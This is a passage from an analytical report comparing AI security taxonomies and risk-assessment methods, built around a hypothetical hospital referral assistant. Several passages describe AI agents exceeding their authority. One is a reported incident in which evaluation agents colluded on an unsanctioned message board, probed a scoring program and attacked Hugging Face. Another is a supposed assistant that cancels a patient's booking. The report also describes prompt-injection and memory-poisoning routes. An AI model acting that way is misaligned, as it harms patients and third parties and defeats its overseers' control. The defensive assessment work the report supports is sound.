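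The hospital needs these distinctions because it would respond to each case differently. Screening incoming mail wouldn't catch letters already on file, and for a malicious tool the hospital would have to examine the tool's code rather than the letters. OWASP's single entry for prompt injection takes less time to apply but doesn't separate these cases, so the hospital would have to make its own notes on how each injection reached the system.

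### How far ATLAS matches ATT&CK

A crosswalk is a table that shows which entries in one catalogue correspond to entries in another. It lets an organisation reuse work, for example by checking whether a new attack would trigger its existing alerts. The ATT&CK links in the ATLAS file form a crosswalk, and because MITRE maintains both catalogues, one might expect their entries to correspond closely.

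| ATLAS records | ATT&CK technique | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | T1078 | One to one |
| Search Open Technical Databases and two of its three sub-techniques (AML.T0000, .001 and .002) | T1596 | Several to one |
| Serverless and AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.004 and .005) | T1583.007 | Several to one |
| Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0106 and AML.T0107) | T1211 | Several to one, probably by mistake |
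| LLM Prompt Injection and its three sub-techniques (AML.T0051) | None | No match |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | None | No match |

Only 37 of the 178 records (about 21 per cent) have a link. Three of the 119 records for agents have one, and none of the 27 agent-only records does. The three are Active Scanning, Obtain Capabilities and Develop Capabilities, which an attacker mostly carries out before touching the system.

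At the hospital, a monitoring service built on ATT&CK might detect a stolen login but would have no label for an assistant that follows instructions in a letter. The assistant uses its own account and tools during the attack, so its copying of diagnoses looks like routine activity to intrusion detection software.

When several ATLAS records link to the same ATT&CK entry, the crosswalk works only from ATLAS to ATT&CK. For example, AML.T0008.005, the resale of access to AI services, leads to ATT&CK's entry for serverless computing, which is roughly right, but someone who starts from that entry can't know which of the two ATLAS records she wants. A link can also be wrong. The link from AML.T0106 to T1211 is probably an error, because ATT&CK has a separate technique, T1212, for stealing passwords through a software flaw. An organisation that copies a crosswalk into its own software should check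 at least the rows it relies on.

ATT&CK is also starting to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October 2026 release, which has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary organisational systems. The release adds some that focus on AI or that AI makes possible. The July ATLAS file predates these new entries and couldn't link to them, so the gap between the two catalogues may now be somewhat smaller than the count suggests.

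### How NIST, Microsoft and Cisco sort the same attacks

NIST AI 100-2e2025 groups attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. Numbers beginning with NISTAML.01 concern availability, those with NISTAML.02 integrity and those with NISTAML.03 privacy. This grouping fits the impact levels in the deployment block well, since they use almost the same three properties. It works less well for attacks that can serve any of these aims. Indirect prompt injection is numbered NISTAML.015, under availability, but the man in the skin-clinic example wanted to read a record, not stop the assistant from working. NIST also discusses the technique under the other aims, but software that sorted the hospital's list by number alone would file this privacy failure under availability.

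Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) starts from the system and the ways it can fail. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that older AI systems also have. Its case study involves an assistant much like the hospital's. Microsoft's researchers sent an e-mail that induced an assistant with a memory to store an instruction to forward certain messages to the attacker later. The attack worked in 40 per cent of attempts, and in more than 80 per cent once the researchers had told the assistant to check its memory before it replied. A hospital that encourages its assistant to read earlier booking notes, so that it makes fewer mistakes with returning patients, may also make such attacks more likely to succeed.

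The network-equipment company Cisco has tried to bring everything into one scheme. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. The level below sub-techniques is procedures, the exact steps and software an attacker uses. The report doesn't count these because there are too many and they change too fast. Each technique's number shows its objective. For example, AITech-1.1 is direct prompt injection, one of four techniques under the first objective, Goal Hijacking.

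This kind of numbering is easy to navigate and lets a manager search by concern. A manager worried about forged messages can look under the objective called Communication Compromise and find attacks that impersonate a user or tamper with a tool's answers. However, each technique is listed under only one objective, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several. In the skin-clinic example, hijacking the goal was only a means of getting the diagnoses, so an assessor who looked only under data theft might miss the technique that made the theft possible.

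Cisco's report also compares its framework with rivals on seven points, and only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets a "no" for "multi-agent/tools". That was only partly fair even in December 2025, since 14 of the 27 agent-only records in the July file have creation dates before that month, and several concern tools. The multi-agent part of the criticism still holds, because ATLAS has hardly anything about one agent attacking another. A buyer can use such a table to find questions to ask, but should look for the answers in the data file.

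For a single agent like the hospital's, ATLAS seems the best main catalogue for attacks. It is free, detailed and open to inspection, and its records show how strong the evidence is. NIST's numbers are worth adding if the hospital has to report by confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the hospital entered every danger under all of these schemes, it would spend its time translating between them, and the extra numbers wouldn't change its choice of safeguards.

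### When there is no outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and in August it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

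Hugging Face could classify its side of the incident with the ordinary catalogues, because to Hugging Face the agents were intruders like any others. OpenAI's side is harder to classify, because its own system went beyond what the company had authorised without any outsider telling it to.

MITRE ATLAS has no entry for an AI agent that strays from its owner's wishes. MITRE defines all 16 tactics by what "the adversary" is trying to do. The nearest technique is probably Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), in which an attacker starts agents inside the victim's systems. MITRE notes that letting such an agent decide for itself means a loss of control for the adversary.

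Treating the agent itself as the adversary works quite well for reconstructing the order of events, but badly for describing what failed. An outside attacker has to obtain access, whereas an agent already has an account, tools and a task from its owner. OpenAI most needs to record where the agents' authority ended and why nothing stopped them there, and a list of intrusion techniques doesn't cover either.

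The same difficulty affects NIST AI 100-2e2025, which is a taxonomy of attacks, and Cisco's framework. In Cisco's framework, Chang and colleagues include accountability and protection from unauthorised use in their definition of AI security, so the incident falls within their subject. But they define an objective as an attacker's goal, and the safety half of the framework sorts harmful content, which the incident didn't involve. CWE can record a contributing mistake, such as running a program with more privileges than it needed (CWE-250), but not that an agent then used those privileges on its own initiative.

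OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency (LLM06) covers such cases, since it includes damaging actions by a model with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, whatever caused the model to go wrong. Rogue Agents (ASI10), on OWASP's list for agents, explicitly covers agents that depart from their authorised scope. However, it describes them as malicious or compromised, and it is debatable whether either word fits agents that were trying to understand a scoring program. Microsoft's taxonomy fits at least as well. It includes excessive agency and insufficient isolation, the latter being close to what METR found, and its definition of a failure mode doesn't require an attacker.

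A hospital's booking assistant is nothing like hundreds of agents with hacking skills, but it can exceed its task without hacking anything. Suppose an urgent referral arrives when the skin clinic is full. The hospital meant the assistant to alert a clerk, but it frees a slot by cancelling the appointment of another patient, who has a suspicious mole. Its booking tool permits this, the referral is genuine, and every system works as designed. If an attacker had caused the cancellation, it would fall under the ATLAS technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101). Because there was no attacker, an assessor who relied on ATLAS alone would leave it out of the profile.

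### The referral assistant's failure modes

The completed block therefore uses ATLAS numbers for attacks, OWASP's or Microsoft's names for failures that need no attacker, and plain words where no catalogue entry fits. The last column ties each row to a fact in the other blocks, so the assessor knows which row to reconsider if that fact changes. For example, if the hospital stopped printing notes on confirmation letters, the assessor would reconsider the disclosure row. The route she found would be gone, but she would still have to check who else can read the notes.

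| Failure mode | Catalogue entry | Maturity in ATLAS | Why it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a referral e-mail | AML.T0093; AML.T0051.001 | Demonstrated; Demonstrated | Anyone can write to the referral inbox |
| It obeys an instruction in a letter on a patient's file | AML.T0099 | Feasible | It reads outside letters in patient records |
| It obeys an instruction that it copied into an earlier note | AML.T0080 | Demonstrated | It reads its own booking notes |
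| It discloses a patient's record to a stranger | AML.T0085.001; AML.T0086 | Demonstrated; Realized | It can read records, and confirmation letters include its notes |
| It moves, cancels or invents bookings on an attacker's instruction | AML.T0053; AML.T0101 | Demonstrated; Realized | Nobody approves its bookings |
| An attacker logs in as the booking office | AML.T0012 | Realized | The assistant shares the office's account |
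| The model or a tool has been tampered with before it reaches the hospital | AML.T0010 | Realized | The hospital can't verify the supplier's model |
| A flood of e-mails stops the assistant or runs up its costs | AML.T0029; AML.T0034 | Demonstrated; Feasible | The inbox is public and every e-mail uses the model |
| It misreads a genuine letter and books the wrong clinic | Microsoft: misinterpretation of instructions | No record | No clerk compares the letter with the booking |
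| It cancels one patient's booking to make room for another | OWASP: Excessive Agency (LLM06) | No record | The booking tool can cancel as well as create |
| The supplier has an outage | None; described in words | No record | The model runs only on the supplier's computers |

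## How the categories are made: literature reviews, observed attacks and system analysis

MITRE ATLAS has no entry for three of the hospital's eleven failure modes, because those three can occur without an attacker. This gap follows from how MITRE builds its catalogue, and lists built in other ways have different gaps. An assessor who knows how a list was built can roughly predict what it will omit.

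Reviewers can combine published lists. Catalogue editors can generalise from observed attacks. Engineers can take one system's design and ask what could go wrong with each part.

### Combining what others have published

The largest list built from the literature is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which first appeared in August 2024. The current version, Version 4 (December 2025), contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was made.

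The work began with a systematic review, a literature search that follows rules set in advance. Databases, reference lists and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that used their decisions to choose which documents to show next. They stopped after 7,945, when relevant documents no longer turned up. They assessed 91 in full and kept 43, and experts have since recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The stopping rule could miss relevant documents. The reviewers had named four key papers that the search ought to find, and the software placed the fourth several thousand documents further down the queue. It appeared almost at once when they switched to a different learning model.

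The next step was to copy each framework's risks into a database in the framework's own wording. The wording matters because "privacy" means protection from government surveillance in one framework and from leaks of a model's training data in another.

Slattery and colleagues then sorted the risks using best-fit synthesis. They chose an existing classification, tried it on the risks they had collected, changed it where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the classification fit. For types of harm, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas. Attacks on AI systems themselves were among the most common risks it didn't cover, so they added a category for them, which is the one that matters most to a security assessor.

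They ended up with two taxonomies, because some frameworks describe causes and others describe harms. The causal taxonomy has three facets: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each facet also has an "other" answer. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
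- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These classes are coarse for security work, as the case of the man who obtained his neighbour's diagnoses from the skin clinic shows. He acted intentionally and after deployment. Because he wrote the instruction and the assistant disclosed the diagnoses, the cause is probably "other", which covers interaction between humans and AI. The harm fits subdomain 2.1, on privacy, and the attack fits 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks. Subdomain 2.2 also covers stolen passwords and poisoned models, so the label doesn't help the hospital choose a control.

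The repository is better at raising subjects that a security specialist wouldn't think of. Subdomain 1.3, for example, covers systems that work less well for some groups. Suppose the assistant misreads letters more often when the doctor writes in a second language. Those doctors' patients would wait longer, even though nobody has attacked the assistant and its average accuracy looks good. The hospital's failure block has an entry for misread letters but none for this pattern, and a clerk who corrected the mistakes one at a time might never notice it.

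The search rules also affect the result. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, so a list of hospital risks wouldn't qualify and a catalogue of attacks probably wouldn't either. They didn't record how likely or severe each risk is. If a risk appears many times in the database, many people have written about it, but it may not happen often.

In the 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has them the other way round. An assessor who cites the repository should therefore give the subdomain's name as well as its number.

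### Generalising from attacks

MITRE's two catalogues have different standards of evidence. ATT&CK includes only behaviour that real adversaries have used. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* page, the editors reject hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and methods that only authorised testers have used. Anyone who proposes a technique has to describe it, give evidence of a real adversary using it, name the closest existing entry and explain the difference. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee acceptance, since the editors favour common behaviour with clear public references.

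A defender who reads an ATT&CK entry therefore knows that the threat is real, but many real attacks are never listed. For an attack to be listed, the victim has to notice it and somebody has to publish an account of it. If the hospital found the hidden instruction in the man's referral, changed a setting and told nobody outside, the attack would not appear in any catalogue.

ATLAS also includes techniques that MITRE rates only Feasible or Demonstrated. These make up 110 of the 178 records in the July 2026 file (62 per cent), including the one for indirect prompt injection, and all of them would fail ATT&CK's test. The looser rule seems right for AI, where systems change quickly and researchers often find an attack before criminals use it. However, it makes an ATLAS record by itself a less reliable guide to how likely an attack is.

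Both catalogues depend on who sends in reports. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with the latest phase of ATLAS, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Five of the 16 are banks, and one, HCA Healthcare, runs hospitals. This is weak evidence of a bias, because most techniques work in any industry. But fewer people would be in a position to report an attack that relied on some peculiarity of referral letters.

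### Working from the design

System analysis requires only a description of the system, not earlier incidents or literature. Two such methods are STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s to find security threats, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s to find ways equipment could break down.

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

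- Spoofing: posing as somebody else.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action when no record can prove it.
- Information disclosure: revealing data to the wrong person.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that one shouldn't have.

The assessor first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the system, the processes that handle the data, the data stores that hold it, and the paths it takes between them. She marks the trust boundaries, such as the one between the hospital's network and the supplier's. Then, for each element, she considers the threats that apply to its type. She skips spoofing for a data store, for instance, because a data store can't pose as anybody. Finally, she records each threat that the design doesn't already prevent.

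A simple diagram of the referral assistant might contain 17 elements. With a common version of the STRIDE chart, they produce 54 questions.

| Type of element | In the hospital | Threats to ask about | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and outside systems | Senders of referrals, clerks, patients who receive letters | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Processes | The assistant's software, the supplier's model | All six | 2 × 6 = 12 |
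| Data stores | Referral inbox, patient records, appointment book | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Data flows | Nine arrows, such as the one from the appointment book to patients | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 × 3 = 27 |

Most of the 54 answers will be uninteresting, but a few are useful. Asking about disclosure on the arrow from the appointment book to patients leads the assessor to the confirmation letter, which they had at first overlooked. Asking about repudiation reveals a problem missing from the failure block, which is that the assistant and the clerks share an account. If a booking disappears, nobody can tell from the log whether a clerk or the assistant cancelled it.

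The result depends on how complete the diagram is. An assessor who drew it from the software's documentation would probably leave out the printed letter, and so wouldn't ask the question that exposes the leak. STRIDE also predates language models. A hidden instruction could count as tampering with the model's input, or as elevation of privilege, because it lets a stranger make bookings. An assessor who had never heard of prompt injection might not think of it under either heading.

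FMEA begins with what the system is supposed to do. For each function, the assessor asks how it could fail, what would follow, what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice. In the usual version she then rates severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

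For the function "book the clinic that the doctor requested", the assistant could book the wrong clinic, book twice or not book at all. The hospital might rate a wrong booking for a patient with suspected cancer 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, since nobody compares the letter with the booking. The product is 216. A confirmation letter that often gives the wrong floor could score 3, 9 and 8, which also gives 216. The hospital should therefore look at severity separately, because the wrong booking is more urgent.

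FMEA is especially good at finding failures in functions meant to catch other failures. The assistant is supposed to alert a clerk when it can't identify a patient. If the alert doesn't arrive, the referral stays in the inbox and everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with it. This failure is also missing from the failure block.

The method works less well for attacks. In the skin-clinic case, the records tool found the right record, the booking tool saved the note, and the printer printed it, all as designed. Only the model's reading of the e-mail went wrong, and an assessor who analysed each function separately could easily overlook the combined effect of the four steps. An occurrence rating also makes little sense for an attack, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it as often as they like.

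### What each method finds at the hospital

The table compares the methods on old entries in the failure block and the three new ones.

| Risk | Literature review (MIT repository) | Observed attacks (ATLAS) | System analysis (STRIDE and FMEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys a hidden instruction | Only as part of a broad class | Yes, in detail | Yes, if the assessor knows that models can do this |
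| Diagnoses leave on a confirmation letter | Only as a privacy risk | The technique, but not the letter | Yes, if the letter is in the diagram |
| The assistant misreads a genuine letter | Yes, as a lack of capability or robustness | No | Yes, through FMEA |
| It misreads some doctors' letters more often (new) | Yes | No | Only if the assessor asks who wrote them |
| Nobody can tell who cancelled a booking (new) | No | No | Yes, through STRIDE |
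| An alert to the clerk fails (new) | Only as part of a broad class | No | Yes, through FMEA |

System analysis works best here partly because the referral assistant is small and the hospital knows its design. For a product with hundreds of functions, the diagram would be large and the assessor would tire long before finishing it. Even the referral assistant's diagram shows the supplier's half of the system as a single box marked "model". An assessor using FMEA can consider what happens if that box gives a wrong answer, but can't identify a backdoor planted during training unless somebody already knows that backdoors exist. That knowledge has to come from literature reviews or observed attacks.

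In practice the methods overlap. Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine frameworks, including one based on 499 reported incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots (*Repository Update*, 2025). A literature review that includes these frameworks also draws indirectly on observation.

### Threats joined to business losses

None of these methods covers what a failure would cost. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, tries to link failures to their costs. He argues that engineers speak of attacks while lawyers and directors speak of fines and lost reputation, so neither side can use the other's assessment. His taxonomy has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply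 chain, and theft of intellectual property. They contain 53 narrower threats, though he gives the number as 52 when describing his method.

The threats in each domain lead to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. Privacy threats, for example, lead mainly to losses of confidentiality and to legal costs such as fines. An organisation can then estimate how often each loss might occur and how large it would be.

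This helps a hospital explain to its board why a leak of records matters. But Huwyler assigns losses to whole domains, and the same threat can cause different losses in different places. He puts prompt injection under misuse, whose business impact he describes as primarily reputational and legal. At the hospital, a hidden instruction could send a cancer patient to the wrong clinic, which is why the hospital has rated integrity high. The five kinds of loss also don't include the patient's injury itself, which would be counted only as a legal or reputational loss.

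Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents that the public AI Incident Database reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and every incident fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61 per cent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 per cent) and supply chain for 7 (5 per cent), which leaves 9 for the other six domains. The paper describes this test inconsistently. In the methods section, the incidents date from 2019–2025 and the most prevalent failures are unreliable outputs and biases, but in the results misuse is the most common and there are few cases of bias.

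### Why full coverage proves little

Full coverage shows that the taxonomy isn't missing a class for any of the 133 incidents, but it is easy to achieve. A taxonomy with the single class "something went wrong with an AI system" would also cover them all, and it would be useless to an assessor.

Coverage also doesn't measure agreement. Two people could each classify all 133 incidents, disagree on every one, and both report 100 per cent coverage. Such disagreement is possible because some of Huwyler's classes overlap. A tampered model that anyone can download fits "Tainted Open-Source Models" under poisoning and "Compromised Pre-trained Model" under supply chain. Theft of a model by querying it appears under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property. Because the losses depend on the domain, a disagreement like this could change the estimate given to the board. The paper doesn't mention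 a second person classifying the incidents independently.

A class's inclusion in the taxonomy also doesn't show that it is useful. Misuse, for example, accounts for 61 per cent of incidents and includes prompt injection, deepfakes, and staff who use AI tools without permission. A hospital would deal with prompt injection by limiting what the assistant can do, and with unauthorised tools by training its staff, so classifying an incident as misuse gives it very little guidance on what to do next.

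Even if the 133 incidents were a random sample, the fact that they all fit the categories would be compatible with about 2 per cent of similar incidents not fitting. (If 2.2 per cent didn't fit, 133 incidents in a row would still fit about one time in twenty.) The sample isn't random, because the database depends on public reports. Huwyler himself suspects that bias and drift rarely appear in it because companies keep such failures to themselves, and a misdirected referral would probably go unreported for the same reason.

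His taxonomy also has links to a NIST framework and an ISO standard, which also depend on judgement. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), which maps ATT&CK techniques to tasks that protect software supply chains, treats mapping as subjective and compares the results of four independent strategies to see where they agree. This takes more work than relying on one expert's reading, but it gives readers some idea of which links are reliable.

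### How much of the field a framework covers

Slattery and colleagues checked each framework in the repository against their 24 subdomains. The average framework covers 8 of them, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7 per cent of frameworks mention risks from several agents working together.

An earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), reports what share of 65 frameworks covers each subdomain. Attacks on AI systems appear in 37 per cent of the frameworks, and leaks of sensitive information in 59 per cent. These figures imply that two frameworks picked at random have only three or four subdomains in common on average. Two assessors who follow different frameworks could therefore produce lists of risks that hardly overlap.

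A framework with a higher score isn't necessarily better, since one that treats a single subject thoroughly will cover only one subdomain. The subdomains also come from the frameworks being scored, so a risk that nobody has written about yet can't lower any framework's score. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extends the work on coverage to rules and policies. It announces a mapping of more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks. The mapping can show which risks lawmakers have noticed, but an assessor still has to find out which ones her system faces.

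### Which method to use first

An assessor of a single system should probably start with its design. If she opens ATLAS first, she may look only for the attacks she has just read about, and she can't tell which records apply until she knows how data moves through the system. Once she has the diagram and the list of functions, she can use ATLAS to find attacks she didn't imagine. The 24 subdomains work well as a last check, a use that Slattery and colleagues recommend for design reviews.

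A regulator who wants one list for thousands of systems might use a different order. She has no single design to analyse, so it makes sense to start with the literature.

| | Literature review | Observed attacks | System analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Broad, with little detail on any one attack | Detailed on attacks; little on accidents | Good for whatever the diagram and list of functions include |
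| Evidence | Somebody has published the risk | A real attack for ATT&CK; research or a demonstration is enough for ATLAS | Reasoning from the design, with no proof that the failure has ever happened |
| Repeatability | Public search rules, but sorting takes judgement | Public rules for ATT&CK, but the editors decide | Fixed steps, but results vary with the diagram and the assessor's knowledge |
| Effort | Heavy for the reviewers; 24 subdomains for the hospital to check | Continuous for MITRE; the hospital has to narrow down 178 records | Falls almost entirely on the hospital, which must repeat it when the design changes |
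| New types of system | Slow, because others must publish first | ATT&CK waits for a real attack; ATLAS can act on a research result | Can start as soon as a design exists |

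## From a profile to controls and a risk rating

The hospital's assessors have a list of fourteen failure modes for the referral assistant, eleven from the profile's failure block and three found by comparing methods. The hospital has to decide which safeguards would help against them and which of those to pay for first. NIST is preparing tables that map types of attack to controls, which would help with the first decision. The second decision needs a risk rating, and researchers at the University of Southampton have proposed a way to calculate one from evidence.

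### From attacks to controls

NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is too long to apply in full, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* selects a baseline set of controls for each impact level. An organisation starts from one of these baselines and tailors it by adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and filling in the blanks that some controls leave. For example, one control requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for their other work, and the organisation must specify which functions. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the rules under which the US government approves cloud services, fills in the blank with "all security functions".

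An overlay is tailoring that somebody has done for many organisations at once. It can build on a baseline or stand alone, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*. The draft outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) published in January builds on one, in three steps:

1. Take the attacks in NIST AI 100-2e2025 and find the controls in SP 800-53 that would prevent or limit them.
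2. Mark the controls that the organisation should already have, on the assumption that its AI system has a moderate impact level and that the moderate baseline is in place.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case, and note whether each applies during the model's training, deployment or maintenance, or continuously.

The third step has two narrow use cases. In one, a model predicts machine breakdowns from an organisation's own sensor data. In the other, a model screens CVs, which is closer to the referral assistant because strangers write the input. The phases help divide the work between supplier and customer. For instance, CM-02, which requires a record of the system's approved configuration, applies during training and maintenance. The hospital does no training, so it can only ask the supplier about that phase.

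NIST gives eleven controls as worked examples, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It adds explanatory text to all eleven and fills in a blank in one, but it adds no requirements. It names 48 more candidates and says the list is incomplete. If the rest are similar, the overlay will mostly explain how familiar safeguards apply to models.

### The entry for least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that nobody should have more access than their work requires. The control's general text, which the website STIG Viewer reproduces in *Least Privilege*, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applied to software like the referral assistant before NIST wrote anything about AI. The table outlines NIST's entry and gives a version the hospital might write.

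| Field | NIST's entry for predictive AI | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege | The same |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes, and in the high baseline |
| Phase | Continuous | Continuous |
| Assumption | Access to the AI system may be part of the organisation's general system for managing identities | The appointment book has its own accounts, which the hospital manages separately |
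| Tailoring | Give users, services, models and pipelines the fewest rights they need; consider a separate identity for each service | Give the assistant its own account, which can create bookings but not move or cancel them |
| Attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, two kinds of poisoning | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection |

The assistant fails this control because it uses the booking office's shared account. Giving it its own account would help with three of the hospital's failure modes. The assistant could no longer cancel an appointment on a stranger's instruction or to make room for another patient, and the log would show whether a clerk or the assistant had made a change.

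The last row shows why the hospital can't copy the entry unchanged. In a predictive system, least privilege mainly keeps people from tampering with the data and the model. In an agent, it limits the harm the model can do if it follows a stranger's instructions, but doesn't stop it from following them. An assessor who kept NIST's attack numbers would therefore record the right control with the wrong reason. Someone reading that record later could wrongly conclude that the hospital can give the assistant more rights because the supplier has secured its training data.

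The hospital can draft the rest of its overlay the same way, using the facts in the profile and the controls NIST has listed.

| Fact in the profile | What could go wrong | Control | The hospital's tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can write to the referral inbox | The assistant obeys a hidden instruction | SI-10(05), restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | Accept referrals on a form with little free text |
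| Confirmation letters include the assistant's notes | A stranger receives a patient's diagnoses | SI-15, information output filtering | Replace free-text notes with a fixed list |
| Clerks and the assistant share an account | Nobody can tell who cancelled a booking | AU-02, event logging | Log each action under its own account |
| The model runs only at the supplier | Referrals wait during an outage | SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Leave e-mails in the inbox and alert a clerk |

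Only the first two rows start from an attack. A method that maps attacks to controls could easily miss the outage and the shared log, even though SP 800-53 has suitable controls for both. The hospital finds both risks because it starts from its profile rather than from AI 100-2e2025 alone.

### When the assistant rates high

NIST's outline is based on a system with a moderate impact level, but the referral assistant has a high impact level for integrity, so the whole system counts as high under FIPS 199 and its companion rules. An overlay built on the moderate baseline doesn't include by default the controls found only in the high baseline, and NIST has so far listed only some of them for the overlay.

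NIST hasn't listed control AC-06(03). STIG Viewer's *Network Access to Privileged Commands* shows it in the high baseline but not the moderate one. The control requires an organisation to allow powerful commands over a network only for stated needs, and to record the reason in its security plan. At the hospital, such a command might rewrite the assistant's system instructions. An administrator who can do this from home can change how the assistant treats every referral, and so can anyone who steals his login.

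The hospital should therefore start from the high baseline, tailor it, and only then apply an overlay. The high baseline costs more, and some of its extra controls protect only confidentiality or availability, which are rated moderate for the assistant. NIST's tailoring guidance lets an organisation relax such a control if its risk assessment supports the change. A profile that recorded only "high" would not show where this was possible, which is a practical reason to keep all three levels.

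NIST has said it will revisit its assumption of a moderate baseline and has asked for alternatives. It could publish the overlay without assuming any baseline, but the list of controls would be much longer and repeat ones that most organisations have. It could also add a short supplement for systems that rate high, which seems more useful to a hospital.

### Outcomes and testable requirements

An overlay specifies controls, while other documents define the same safeguard by the result it should achieve or by a test that a product must pass. The hospital will encounter both kinds, which are confusingly also called profiles.

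NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice on AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Outcome PR.AA-05, for example, is that an organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions and applies least privilege. It has priority 1 for securing AI systems, and Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give agents only the permissions their role needs. They also refer the reader to AC-06 and related controls, which a hospital can use to get from the outcome to the overlay.

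One hospital might meet this outcome by limiting the assistant's account, while another leaves the account as it is and has a clerk approve each booking. This freedom suits managers who need to plan across many systems, but it gives an assessor less to check. Two people could look at the same shared account and disagree about whether the hospital "incorporates" least privilege.

Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities subjective and base it on observation and expert judgement. Priority 3 means "foundational", not unimportant, so a hospital shouldn't treat the numbers as a measure of risk. The draft is also unfinished. NIST has renamed it and was still reviewing comments in autumn 2026, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for consistent terms for AI as one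 theme of a workshop in January.

Protection profiles come from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. A protection profile covers a class of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. It sets out the threats, the assumptions about where people will use the product, and the requirements that follow. A supplier states how its product meets the requirements, an approved laboratory tests the product, and a national authority issues a certificate.

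A protection profile for booking tools might require the tool to refuse a cancellation from any account without the right to cancel. A laboratory can test this by logging in with such an account and trying to cancel a booking. A requirement that the model never follow instructions in an e-mail would be harder to test, because a model that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. A certificate also applies only to the version tested, and the hospital's supplier can change the model at any time. Protection profiles therefore suit the tools and the tool server better than the model.

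| | Overlay | Cyber AI Profile | Protection profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One type of system in use | An organisation's whole security programme | One class of product |
| Least privilege at the hospital | The assistant's account can only create bookings | The hospital manages the assistant's permissions and reviews them | The booking tool refuses a cancellation from an account without that right |
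| Who checks | The hospital's assessor | The hospital's managers or auditors | An approved laboratory |

### A rating calculated from evidence

A list of controls doesn't show which missing control matters most, so assessors often settle this by discussion. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a four-step method for replacing most of that discussion with fixed rules.

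First, an assessor scores each control from 0 to 3 by examining an artefact, such as a configuration file or a log. The scoring guide covers 62 controls. For limits on how often someone can call a service, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to traffic.

Second, the method combines control scores into a strength for each mitigation in ATLAS, which lists defences as well as attacks. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation. Others are compensating, which means that any one of them will do:

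mitigation strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

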